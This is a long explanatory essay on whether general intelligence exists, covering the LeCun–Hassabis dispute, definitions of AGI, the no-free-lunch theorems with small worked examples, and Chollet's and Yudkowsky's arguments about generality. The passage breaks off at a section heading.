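# Is there such a thing as general intelligence? No free lunch, Occam's razor, and the breadth and power of agents

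## What is being denied when someone says there is no general intelligence?

In most of this debate, general intelligence means the ability to do well, or to learn to do well, on a wide range of the problems found in our world. A machine with this ability would be an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they aim to build. Psychologists use a similar phrase, the general factor or *g*, for the statistical pattern that people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on other kinds. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* points out that this correlation between human abilities doesn't mean humans are intelligent across all domains.

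Some researchers deny that general intelligence exists. Others think the first group is denying a claim nobody makes. Both can be right, because the word "general" covers several claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

The best-known recent denial came from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and winner of the Turing Award, on a podcast episode of 15 December 2025, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, that human intelligence is highly specialised, and that our feeling of being general is an illusion. Two months later, at a summit in India, he said the illusion arises because we can imagine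 only the problems we can understand, so we don't notice our failures, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. His examples of things that people do badly and computers do well were route planning, chess and solving equations.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, a technical term from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is the ability to do well across all computable environments, meaning all those a computer program could generate. Hassabis called brains "extremely general" but did not claim that people have universal intelligence. His evidence was that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, went on to invent chess, science and the 747.

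Both men conceded a good deal. Hassabis granted the practical force of the no-free-lunch theorem, the result that all learning algorithms perform equally when averaged over all problems of a kind. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around the problems it is learning. LeCun has said that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* observed that this would satisfy most people's definition of AGI, and another described the reasonable version of LeCun's view as a complaint about terminology. An earlier talk in Paris supports that reading. According to *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said there that his group at Meta preferred the name "advanced machine intelligence" because human intelligence is specialised, which makes "AGI" a misnomer.

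The disagreement between Hassabis and LeCun also doesn't reflect optimism or pessimism about today's systems, at least not in a simple way. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 both men said current large language models (systems such as Gemini, which learn from vast amounts of text) fell short of human-level intelligence, and Hassabis said they were "nowhere near" it. They differ on what comes next. By May, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, Hassabis thought AGI possible within five years, while LeCun was still saying that language models are not intelligent.

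### A baker's vocabulary

An *agent* is someone or something that receives observations and chooses actions, and that we judge by how well it reaches its goals. A baker, for example, observes the colour of a crust and the weight of a loaf, and chooses whether to leave the loaf in the oven or take it out.

Suppose the baker has baked two loaves, one of 500 grams that took 30 minutes and one of 1,000 grams that took 40. A customer now orders a 750-gram loaf. A *learning algorithm* is the rule the baker uses to get from the two past loaves to a baking time for the new one. The baker could assume that time rises steadily with weight, which gives 35 minutes, or that every loaf takes 30 minutes except loaves of exactly one kilogram. Both assumptions fit the two past loaves perfectly, so the data cannot show which is right. Whatever makes the baker prefer the first assumption is an *inductive bias*,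 and without one the baker has no reason to pick any baking time over any other.

One way to write down such a bias is as a *prior*, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any data come in. A baker who gives the steady rule 95% and the odd one 5% will bake the new loaf for 35 minutes. If that loaf needs only 30, probability shifts from the steady rule to the odd one.

Two more terms describe how good the agent is. *Breadth* is the range of tasks it can handle. This baker, for example, also keeps the accounts, plans the delivery round and calms angry customers. *Power* is how well it does those tasks, such as how good the bread is. A bread machine has very little breadth, but it may still bake a better loaf than a tired baker.

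### Four claims under one word

When someone asserts or denies that an agent is generally intelligent, the claim at stake may be any of these:

- **Success on every possible problem.** The baker would do well even in kitchens where baking time jumps about lawlessly from one gram to the next.
- **Success on a wide range of real problems.** The baker does well, or can learn to, at bread, accounts, deliveries and a great many other things that life in this world requires.
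- **One mechanism behind the success.** The baker learns baking, bookkeeping and diplomacy by the same procedure, as opposed to having a separate knack for each.
- **Feasibility with limited resources.** The baker can do all this with one brain, in one lifetime, from a modest number of loaves.

LeCun clearly denies that any intelligence can succeed on every possible problem. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* makes the same point with a thought experiment in which people try to predict what a complicated abstract computer, chosen at random, will do. They would probably be hopeless at it. If the denial goes no further than this, it is true, and almost no one disputes it. Hassabis does not, and Johnson reports that some researchers who believe AGI has already arrived also regard universal mastery as unrealistic, since no individual can do every cognitive task. The essay *General intelligence*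 instead uses the term comparatively, describing humans as having "significantly more generally applicable intelligence than chimpanzees" and suggesting that a future machine might have significantly more than humans.

The two sides are closer on the range of real problems people can solve than their tone suggests. LeCun and three co-authors replied to Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They grant that people can do, or quickly learn, an impressive range of things, but they refuse to call that range general because they think it stops at the tasks that mattered for our survival. Aircraft design is an awkward case for that boundary, because people learned to do it even though our ancestors' survival never depended on it. They answer that evolution gave us a strong ability to adapt, but only within a range.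 That may be so, but the range then has to be wide enough to include designing 747s, and a range that wide is most of what Hassabis was asserting.

Neither LeCun nor Hassabis focused on whether general intelligence is a single mechanism. LeCun comes closer to affirming one than his slogan suggests. On the podcast he described intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and using the predictions to plan, which sounds like one kind of process at work in many tasks. Hassabis speaks of "the architecture" of a general system, which also suggests one design. One can accept the breadth and reject the single mechanism, as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* roughly does. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, but denies that this ability is a unified capacity or that a single number could measure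 it without being arbitrary.

The real disagreement is about feasibility. Goldfeder and colleagues say that finite memory, time and attention limit people to a tiny fraction of possible problems. Hassabis accepts these limits but thinks they don't undermine the important point, which for him is about Turing machines.

### What the appeal to Turing machines establishes

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation that any computer can, given the right program on its tape. Hassabis argues that the architecture of a general system is, in this sense, "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and that human brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data for many uses) are approximate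 Turing machines.

The words "given enough" matter most in that sentence. Suppose the baker has twenty deliveries to make and wants the shortest route. There are about 2.4 billion billion orders in which to visit twenty addresses. With a pencil, unlimited paper and unlimited patience, the baker could measure every route and find the best one, as a computer would. At one route per second, this would take about 77 billion years, more than five times the age of the universe. The baker can therefore solve the problem in the Turing machine sense, but can't use this method to make the deliveries, and will settle for a decent route found by eye. So LeCun's remark that people are terrible at route planning is compatible with Hassabis's remark that brains are approximately universal computers.

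Being able to compute something is also different from being able to learn it. A universal machine can run any program it is given, but it won't necessarily find the right program from examples. A new laptop is as close to a Turing machine as a physical object can be, yet it learns nothing until someone installs software that learns. Hassabis does say "learning", and he includes data in his list of requirements, but universality alone doesn't provide a learning algorithm or an inductive bias. It also doesn't determine how much data a brain would need or whether the brain's biases suit the problem.

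Goldfeder and colleagues give the first kind of reply. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete (able to run any program, given enough memory), and say it would not matter much if they were, because real constraints determine what we can do. They also deny confusing universal intelligence with the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources, and say that humans have neither. This is a fair answer to the Turing machine argument, but it does not address Hassabis's other evidence, chess and aircraft, which people produced with ordinary brains and within ordinary lifetimes.

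### Definitions that differ in scope and in kind

Published definitions of AGI, and of intelligence more broadly, differ in the same ways. Goldfeder and colleagues sort them by scope and by whether the system must already be able to *do* the tasks or must be able to *learn* them. The scope can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or the important part of what humans can do. The three definitions below vary widely in scope, and the last column gives the fault that Goldfeder and colleagues find in each.

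| Whose definition | What the system must do | Which tasks count | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Achieve goals in a wide range of environments | All computable environments | Not feasible with finite resources |
| Hassabis | "Pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" | Human cognitive tasks | Not really general: tied to humans, and omits physical tasks |
| OpenAI | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Work with economic value | Not assessable: the set of tasks keeps growing |

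The objection to Hassabis's definition depends on reading "general" as "without exception". People ordinarily use the word more loosely, as when they call a doctor a general practitioner even though she does not treat every disease. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are arguing over words. They answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, because researchers who believe that humans are general may aim too narrowly by trying to copy humans. This is a reason to choose the label carefully, but it is not evidence about how broad human abilities are.

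All three definitions in the table are about what a system can do. François Chollet, an AI researcher, instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard the generalisation was. By this standard, an apprentice who masters rye bread in two days may be more intelligent than a baker with thirty years' experience who makes better rye bread but can no longer learn anything else.

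Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent. In May 2026, LeCun argued against language models on the grounds that intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without prior training, not stored knowledge or skills. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said at about the same time that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, and that they still cannot learn from experience. Hassabis uses both standards. He defines AGI by the ability to do human tasks, but his argument against LeCun is about the ability to learn computable ones, and a system could pass either test and fail the other.

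### An older and more exact denial

A member of the internet forum LessWrong had earlier made a different denial, claiming that no algorithm behaves intelligently across many domains. The claim was an entry in the Irrationality Game, in which members posted beliefs they expected the rest of the forum to find improbable, each with a rough probability, and readers upvoted comments they disagreed with. When others objected, the member accepted that the claim should cover only algorithms that a computer can run efficiently.

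A procedure could approach every problem by trying all possible programs, shortest first, until one fits the observations. On paper, its breadth is enormous. But the number of programs doubles with every extra bit of length, so at 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, there are already some 10<sup>30</sup> to try. Anyone who denies that there is general intelligence has to exclude procedures like this one, and the natural reason to do so is that nobody could ever run them.

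As qualified, the forum claim is that no single mechanism with limited resources succeeds across a wide range of domains. Human achievements alone don't refute this, because the brain might be a bundle of special-purpose mechanisms. Turing machines don't refute it either, because they have unlimited tape. Another participant objected that breadth and power are separate dimensions, so limited resources might restrict how well an agent performs without restricting how many things it can do.

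Every ordinary computer in a sense runs "one algorithm", a loop that fetches the next instruction and carries it out, but which problems it can solve depends almost entirely on its programs. A real counterexample to the forum claim would therefore be a single learning algorithm that is practical to run and works out for itself how to do well in many unlike domains. Finding one would not refute LeCun's statement about humans, because success on any number of real problems still falls short of success on all possible ones.

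## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

Hassabis granted LeCun that the no-free-lunch theorem has practical force. The theorem is a precise version of the claim that nothing succeeds on every possible problem. The name in fact covers several theorems. Some are about learning from examples and others about searching for the best option. Some compare averages, while others construct a single problem on which a given learner fails. Nobody disputes the proofs, but people often leave out the assumptions when they quote the results.

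### Learning from labelled examples

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, start from a finite set of inputs, *X*, and a finite set of labels, *Y*. A problem is a function *f* that gives every input its true label. In supervised learning, the learner sees the true labels of some inputs, which are its training data, and then has to label the rest. Its loss is the proportion of these remaining inputs that it labels wrongly.

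Now suppose that every function from *X* to *Y* is equally likely to be the true one. Then for any learning algorithm, and any choice of training inputs,

expected loss = (|*Y*| − 1) / |*Y*|

where |*Y*| is the number of labels. With two labels the expected loss is 1/2, and with ten labels it is 9/10, which is what a learner would get by guessing at random. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the algorithm.

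The proof relies on the fact that a function can take any value at an input the learner hasn't seen, whatever values it takes elsewhere. The functions that fit the training data therefore divide equally among the possible labels for that input. Each label has probability 1/|*Y*|, just as it had before the learner saw the data, so whichever label the learner picks is right with probability 1/|*Y*|. Lattimore and Hutter give the example that, under the uniform assumption, a green sky tomorrow is just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

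### Eight bowls of oatmeal

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. Three binary digits describe it, so there are eight kinds of bowl, from 000 to 111. Each kind is either tasty (T) or not (N), which makes 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible labellings.

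Suppose a learner has tasted six of the eight bowls and found none of them tasty. Only bowls 110 and 111 remain, so four of the 256 labellings fit these results. The table below shows how many errors three different guesses would make under each of the four.

| True labels of 110 and 111 | Guess N, N | Guess N, T | Guess T, T |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, N | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| N, T | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| T, N | 1 | 2 | 1 |
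| T, T | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

Guessing N, N continues the pattern and guessing T, T breaks it, but every possible guess about the last two bowls averages one error over the four completions. This doesn't depend on the first six bowls all being bad. There are 64 ways to label six bowls, and each leaves four completions with the same averages, so the result holds over all 256 labellings.

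Prediction rules can have the same distribution of errors, not just the same average. In another of Sterkenburg and Grünwald's examples, someone predicts each morning, for three days, whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on the days before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule is right on all three days in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in three, and wrong every time in one. This is true both of a rule that predicts each breakfast will be like the previous day's and of a rule that predicts the opposite.

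Labels can also depend on chance, so that a hot, bright, reeking bowl is tasty only some of the time. If all probabilities of tastiness between 0 and 1 are equally likely for each kind of bowl, every learner's expected error on unseen bowls is again 1/2.

### Searching for the best option

Search is a different task. The agent tries options one at a time, learns how good each one is, and uses what it has learned to choose the next. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for it. Their search space is a finite set of points, and an unknown function *f* gives each point one of finitely many values. A search algorithm is a rule that looks at the points visited so far, with their values, and picks a new point. For any two algorithms *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, and any number *m* of points visited,

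Σ<sub>*f*</sub> P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*<sub>1</sub>) = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*<sub>2</sub>)

Here *d* is a sequence of *m* values that the search might find, and the sum runs over all possible functions. The equation means that each sequence turns up equally often whichever algorithm is used, so any measure of success that depends only on the values found has the same average for both algorithms. The result also covers algorithms that choose points at random.

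Suppose a baker has a new oven with three shelves, each of which bakes either well (1) or badly (0). The baker has time to test two shelves and hopes to find at least one good one. One plan is to test the top shelf and then the middle one, whatever the first result. A more flexible plan is to test the top shelf, then the middle one if the top one is good or the bottom one if it is bad. The table shows what the baker would find with each plan in each of the eight possible ovens.

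| Oven (top, middle, bottom) | Fixed plan finds | Flexible plan finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each of the four possible sequences appears twice in each column, and both plans find a good shelf in six of the eight ovens. The flexible plan finds the good shelf and the other plan misses it when only the bottom shelf is good, and the reverse happens when only the middle shelf is good.

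Wolpert and Macready's own example is more startling. Hill climbing is a search method that keeps moving to the highest neighbouring point, while hill descending keeps moving to the lowest. Averaged over all possible landscapes, the two are equally good at finding the top of a hill. Hill climbing works when high ground tends to lie near other high ground, but in most of the landscapes in that average, the height of one point doesn't help predict the height of the next.

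Algorithms with the same average performance can still differ in other ways. Wolpert and Macready point out that one algorithm might beat another by a wide margin on a few functions and lose on many others, but never by much. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid losing badly would have reason to prefer it, even if every function were equally likely.

### A task on which each learner fails

In *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove that every learner fails on some task on which another learner succeeds. This version of the theorem does not compare averages. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, wrote out the textbook's proof in a form that a computer can check.

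The exact statement concerns a learner that receives *m* labelled examples at random, where *m* is less than half the number of possible inputs. Whatever algorithm the learner uses, there is a task that some rule labels perfectly but on which the learner has, with probability at least 1/7, an error rate above 1/8. Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million possible inputs, so the theorem still applies to a learner with half a million examples.

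In the proof, an adversary picks 2*m* inputs and considers every possible way to label them. After *m* examples, at least half of these inputs are still unseen. For any unseen input, the labellings form pairs that differ only on that input. The learner sees the same examples under both labellings in a pair, so it makes the same guess, which is wrong under exactly one of them. Averaged over all labellings, the learner therefore gets half of the unseen inputs wrong, which is at least a quarter of all 2*m* inputs.

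If the learner's expected error, averaged over labellings, is at least 1/4, then at least one labelling gives an expected error of at least 1/4, and the adversary chooses that one. The figures of 1/7 and 1/8 follow from this bound. If the learner's error exceeded 1/8 with probability less than 1/7, its expected error would be below 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4, which contradicts the bound.

The learner that succeeds on this task can be very stupid. It could ignore the data and always give the labelling that the adversary happened to choose, so its success is no evidence that it would do well on any other task.

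Although the proof uses an average, its conclusion doesn't depend on how likely any task is. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, calls such results "absolute", and calls the averaged ones "measure-relative" because they hold only for some ways of weighting the possible situations. The absolute result needs weaker assumptions but also proves less. It doesn't show that all learners perform equally well, since it would hold even if one learner failed on a single task in a million and another failed on half of all tasks.

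Belot's own theorems show how different the two kinds of result can be. In his setting, an agent watches an endless sequence of zeros and ones and tries to predict each next digit. For every prediction method, there is another that eventually gets every digit right on all the sequences where the first method does, and on some others too. So some methods are strictly better than others, but there is no best one. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had similarly argued that for any learning machine, one could build another that learns everything the first can and more. Belot also proves that every method fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on. The sequences it eventually predicts correctly form a countable set, meaning one that could be written out as a numbered list, while those it fails on form an uncountable set.

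The adversary in the textbook proof must be free to choose any labels. A learner can remove this freedom by restricting the hypotheses it considers, and it will then succeed if the truth is among them. Suppose the baker assumes that, after half an hour in the oven, loaves below some unknown weight are done and heavier ones aren't. A single loaf could still have either label, but if two loaves differ in weight, no cut-off can make the heavier one done and the lighter one not, so one of the four labellings is impossible.

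The VC dimension of a class of hypotheses, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For the baker's rule it is 1. A class is learnable if, with enough examples, a learner can get arbitrarily close to the best hypothesis in the class, with arbitrarily high confidence. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that a class of yes-or-no hypotheses is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. They sum up the reason in a maxim, "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless." If the dimension is infinite, then however many examples the learner sees, there is a larger set of inputs that the adversary can again label in any way.

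### What the equal averages depend on

The averaged theorems need several conditions, and some matter more than others.

The no-free-lunch theorems for learning count only errors on unseen inputs. A learner that remembers the six bowls it has tasted will average one error over all eight bowls, while a learner that ignores its data will average four. Memory helps even when every labelling is equally likely, but the theorems exclude this advantage by design. In large problems the exclusion makes little difference, because a new input is almost never one the learner has seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald calculate that with 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and fewer than a million examples, the two ways of counting error differ by less than about one part in a million. The search theorem similarly counts only visits to new points. An algorithm that keeps returning to the same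 point can do worse than one that doesn't.

The theorems also leave out computation time. Wolpert and Macready measure the length of a search by the number of points it visits, so an algorithm that computes for a century before each test ties with one that chooses instantly.

The learning theorem, as stated above, treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that the penalty for calling a bad bowl tasty is ten times the penalty for calling a tasty bowl bad. Then a learner that always answers "not tasty" gets, on average, a tenth of the penalty of one that always answers "tasty", even if all 256 labellings are equally likely. This is a free lunch, but the learner gets it by avoiding the mistake with the larger penalty, without learning anything.

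Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the theorems also require a learning algorithm to be a fixed rule that maps data to answers. Many standard methods need the user to supply a set of hypotheses as well as data. The theorems then apply to the method together with that set, and the set provides much of the inductive bias.

The most important condition is the distribution over problems. A uniform distribution is enough for the equality but isn't always necessary. Suppose someone tells the oatmeal taster that an even number of the eight bowls are tasty, and that all such labellings are equally likely. This rules out half of the 256 labellings. After six bad bowls, the last two must be both bad or both tasty. Guessing the same label for both gives either no errors or two, and guessing different labels always gives one, so every guess still averages one error in two. This exact regularity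 doesn't help a learner who has seen only six bowls, though it would help one who had seen seven, because the eighth label would then be certain.

Search algorithms also perform equally well on average under many non-uniform distributions, including those in which each point's value is drawn independently with the same odds. If every shelf has a 90% chance of being good, regardless of the others, it doesn't matter which shelves the baker tests. But someone who always predicts "good" will be right nine times in ten. A distribution can therefore give no search algorithm an advantage over the others while giving some predictors a large one. English extended the search theorem to an uncountable set of distributions in *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers*.

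Igel and Toussaint report an exact condition for search when the average runs over only some of the possible functions, all equally weighted. All algorithms then have equal averages if and only if the set of functions is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling a function's values among the points always produces another function in the set. The three ovens with exactly one good shelf form such a set. Whatever order the baker tests the shelves in, the good shelf comes up first in one oven, second in another and third in the last. But if the baker learns that the bottom shelf is never the good one, the two remaining ovens don't form a closed set, and a plan that starts at the bottom wastes a test.

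Igel and Toussaint add that closed sets make up a negligible share of all possible sets, and infer that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form one. This count shows that the equality is fragile, but not which algorithm will do better when it fails.

### From Watanabe to Wolpert

Sterkenburg and Grünwald identify Satosi Watanabe's 1969 "theorem of the ugly duckling" as a precursor of the no-free-lunch theorems. Watanabe showed that if every possible property counts equally, any two things are as alike as any other two. In the example of the eight bowls, a property is a way of answering yes or no for each bowl, so there are 256 properties, and any two bowls share exactly 64. To call two bowls similar, one has to decide that some properties matter more than others. Tom Mitchell made the corresponding point about machine learning in 1980, when he argued that a learner cannot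 generalise beyond its data without a bias.

David Wolpert published early versions of the learning theorem in 1992, and Cullen Schaffer presented a version in 1994 as a "conservation law for generalization performance". Wolpert published a fuller treatment in 1996 and credited the phrase "no free lunch" to the computer scientist David Haussler. R. Bharat Rao and two colleagues had already shown in 1995 that Schaffer's law amounts to the trivial statement that a guess about an unseen label is wrong half the time if both labels are equally likely. They described the uniform distribution as the definition of a random universe, in which learning is impossible.

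According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Wolpert said in 1992 only that a uniform distribution of problems could not be ruled out in advance, but in 1996 he argued that it was in a sense the average case. He had shown that all algorithms also perform equally well when one averages over all possible distributions of problems, instead of over the problems themselves. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this average still relies on a uniformity assumption, since one can ask why all distributions should count equally.

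*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) denies that the theorems recommend a uniform distribution and calls it a tool for proving things about other distributions. Wolpert thinks the search theorem matters mainly because it shows that an algorithm which does particularly well on one set of functions must do correspondingly badly on all the others. Which set matters more depends on the distribution. Under any distribution, uniform or not, an algorithm's expected performance is the sum, over all problems, of each problem's probability times the algorithm's performance on it. The baker's two plans give different results in only two ovens, and each plan does better in one of them, so the flexible plan is better exactly when an oven whose only good shelf is at the bottom is more likely than one whose only good shelf is in the middle.

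## Do the theorems show that a general learner is impossible?

In 2017, two years before he defined intelligence as learning efficiency, François Chollet argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that the no-free-lunch theorem proves it. His essay opposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI slightly better than people at solving problems designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until machines far surpass people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

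### The missing premise

Chollet's argument has roughly these steps:

1. Averaged over all possible problems, no problem-solving algorithm beats chance.
2. An intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm.
3. So no intelligence beats chance when we average over all possible problems.
4. So every intelligence is specialised, and none is general.

His examples of specialisation were AI systems that only play Go or classify images, an octopus specialised in being an octopus, and a human specialised in being human.

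Steps 1 to 3 are sound, given the conditions of the theorem. Step 4 follows if "general" means successful on every possible problem. But if it means successful on a wide range of real-world problems, the argument also needs the premise that the problems an agent meets resemble a uniform draw from all possible problems.

Hardly anyone believes this premise, which would make past experience useless as a guide. It would also undermine Chollet's own conclusion, because an agent facing uniformly random problems would do no better than chance. Humans wouldn't be good even at human tasks, and no agent would be specialised in anything.

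A sceptic could drop the averages and use the absolute theorems, which need no assumption about how likely each problem is. In a particularly strong one, Belot proved that every prediction method has what Sterkenburg and Grünwald call an "evil twin", another method that performs well only in situations where the original doesn't. But a method with an evil twin can still succeed on every problem that anyone will ever meet.

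The essay *General intelligence* gives an example of a problem that no general agent can solve. Someone picks a long random string and publishes its hash, and the agent has to find the string. The hash is easy to compute from the string but, if the hash function is secure, practically impossible to reverse. A program that already contains the string will answer correctly, and no other agent will, however intelligent. This is a real limit on generality, but it would be odd to call people narrow because of it.

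### Four ways to predict a coin

Yudkowsky's main reply compares four ways of predicting a sequence of coin flips, from the least general to the most.

The least general predictor is a fixed rule that always gives heads a probability of 73%. No rule does better on a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, but this one never learns anything.

Laplace's rule of succession does learn. It starts from the assumption that every frequency of heads between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives

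P(next flip is heads) = (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

Before any flips, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails, it gives heads 5/6 and tails 1/6. Suppose the coin lands heads 73% of the time. If 9 of the first 12 flips are heads, the rule gives 10/14, or 71%, and if 146 of the first 200 are heads, it gives 147/202, or just under 73%. The estimate also gets close if the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, since 14 heads in 200 flips give 15/202, or about 7%.

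A human is more general than Laplace's rule. A person who sees the sequence HTTHTTHTTHTT soon predicts each flip with near certainty. Laplace's rule only counts heads and tails, so it settles on a probability of about 1/3 for heads on every flip.

Solomonoff induction, the most general of the four, uses a prior over all programs that favours shorter ones. It does well whenever a program much shorter than the data could have generated the data. No computer can run it, so it serves only as an ideal.

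All of this is consistent with the theorem. Giving one sequence a higher probability means giving others a lower one, and if we only count right and wrong guesses, every predictor has the same average score over all possible sequences. To measure what a predictor loses by being general, we can score its probabilities instead. A common penalty is log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the predictor gave to what happened. The penalty for a 50% forecast is one bit whatever happens, and the penalty for a 25% forecast of something that then happens is two bits.

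The table shows the total penalty over 100 flips. The pattern-spotter, a very simple stand-in for the human, gives a prior of 99% to Laplace's rule and 1% to the sequence that repeats HTT.

| The 100 flips | Always 50% | Always 73% | Laplace's rule | Pattern-spotter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 heads, no pattern | 100 | 117 | 103 | 103 |
| 73 heads, no pattern | 100 | 84 | 87 | 87 |
| 7 heads, no pattern | 100 | 179 | 41 | 41 |
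| HTT repeated | 100 | 140 | 96 | 7 |

Laplace's rule does 3 bits worse on the coin that suits the fixed rule, but 138 bits better on the coin that rarely lands heads. The pattern-spotter saves 89 bits on the repeating sequence, and its extra penalty in all other cases is at most about 0.015 bits, too small to appear in the table.

Yudkowsky says that none of his four predictors need do much worse than a constant 50% forecast in a random world. That is true of Laplace's rule, whose penalty could not exceed 103 bits even if an adversary chose the 100 flips. But the fixed rule's penalty on a fair coin stays 17% higher than the constant forecast's, however many flips there are. This exception helps his case, because the fixed rule is the least general of the four predictors and does worst in a random world.

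Laplace's rule does worse than the constant forecast on about 96% of all possible sequences of 100 flips. A uniform average counts all those sequences equally, so it makes the rule look like a poor choice. Yudkowsky answers that the sequences are not equally common in our world, where after a million heads in a row, another head is more likely than a tail.

### The brain in the octopus

Chollet also gave an argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. He doubted that a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea would survive for more than a few days, because human brains come with built-in expectations about hands, a mouth, and eyes that move with the head.

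Yudkowsky replies that built-in expectations can take two forms. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like the fixed 73% rule, unable to learn any other body. Or it might be like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. That rule also starts at 73%, since (72 + 1)/(98 + 2) = 0.73, but its estimate can change. After 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, the estimate would be down to 13%, and after 10,000 it would be below 8%.

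Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know which comparison is right for the motor cortex. He expects that people using their whole intelligence could learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a console, much as they learn to fly aeroplanes. People also function on the Moon, which evolution did not prepare them for. He thinks this is because the Moon is like the Earth at a deep level, in that past experience is still a guide to what will happen next. He accepts that human intelligence would stop working in a universe where that wasn't so.

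So a strong inductive bias doesn't by itself make a learner narrow. It matters whether evidence can overturn the bias, and how much evidence that takes.

### What critics and sceptics agree on

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was less patient with Chollet in *Quickies*, a blog post from December 2017. He described the no free lunch theorem as the trivial statement that you can't beat brute-force search on random instances of an optimisation problem, and said that citing it to show anything useful about the limits of AI "is not a promising sign". He found some valuable criticisms in Chollet's essay, but thought Chollet's certainty was about as unjustified as the near-certainty of the futurist Ray Kurzweil on the other side.

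The same answer now appears in introductory material. According to AISafety.info, an AGI needs to perform well only in our universe, and bad performance in universes without the same structure can offset its success here. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers the theorem as an objection to any formal definition of intelligence and replies that intelligence is suited only to problems that arise in worlds with regularities.

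Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) makes a distinction that his earlier essay lacked. It defines "generality" as the ability to handle entirely new tasks within the range of human experience. "Universality" would extend this to any task that one could practically tackle in our universe. Both differ from success on "any task at all", which is the subject of the theorem. Chollet doesn't consider universality a reasonable goal for AI. He credits humans with generality, but stresses that it is general only in a limited sense.

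Blake Richards, who works on neuroscience and AI at McGill University, is a more careful sceptic. In an interview, he agreed with LeCun that the theorem rules out an AI that is good at literally everything. But he added that "everything" includes bizarre tasks nobody wants done, and that there is no mathematical proof about the tasks we do care about. He takes humans as proof that human-level generality is possible, and doesn't exclude something more general. But he doubts that one system will ever predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, design new materials and also chat about a grandmother's latest visit. He expects separate systems for science, robotics and conversation.

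His main evidence was experimental. Language models were impressive at transferring what they had learned to related language tasks, but he had seen no convincing demonstration of transfer to arbitrary tasks. He also read the results for Gato, a DeepMind model trained on many kinds of task, as showing that training within a domain still helped more than training across all domains. His claim is a prediction about how trained networks will perform, and results from better networks could refute it.

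Richards also said that a true jack of all trades would be mediocre at everything. The theorem implies this only if "everything" means all possible tasks. It doesn't imply that a system must be worse at folding proteins because it can also hold a conversation, since the tasks it does badly might never come up. A trade-off between useful tasks would have to have another cause, such as limited memory or training time.

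### Knowing that the world has structure isn't enough

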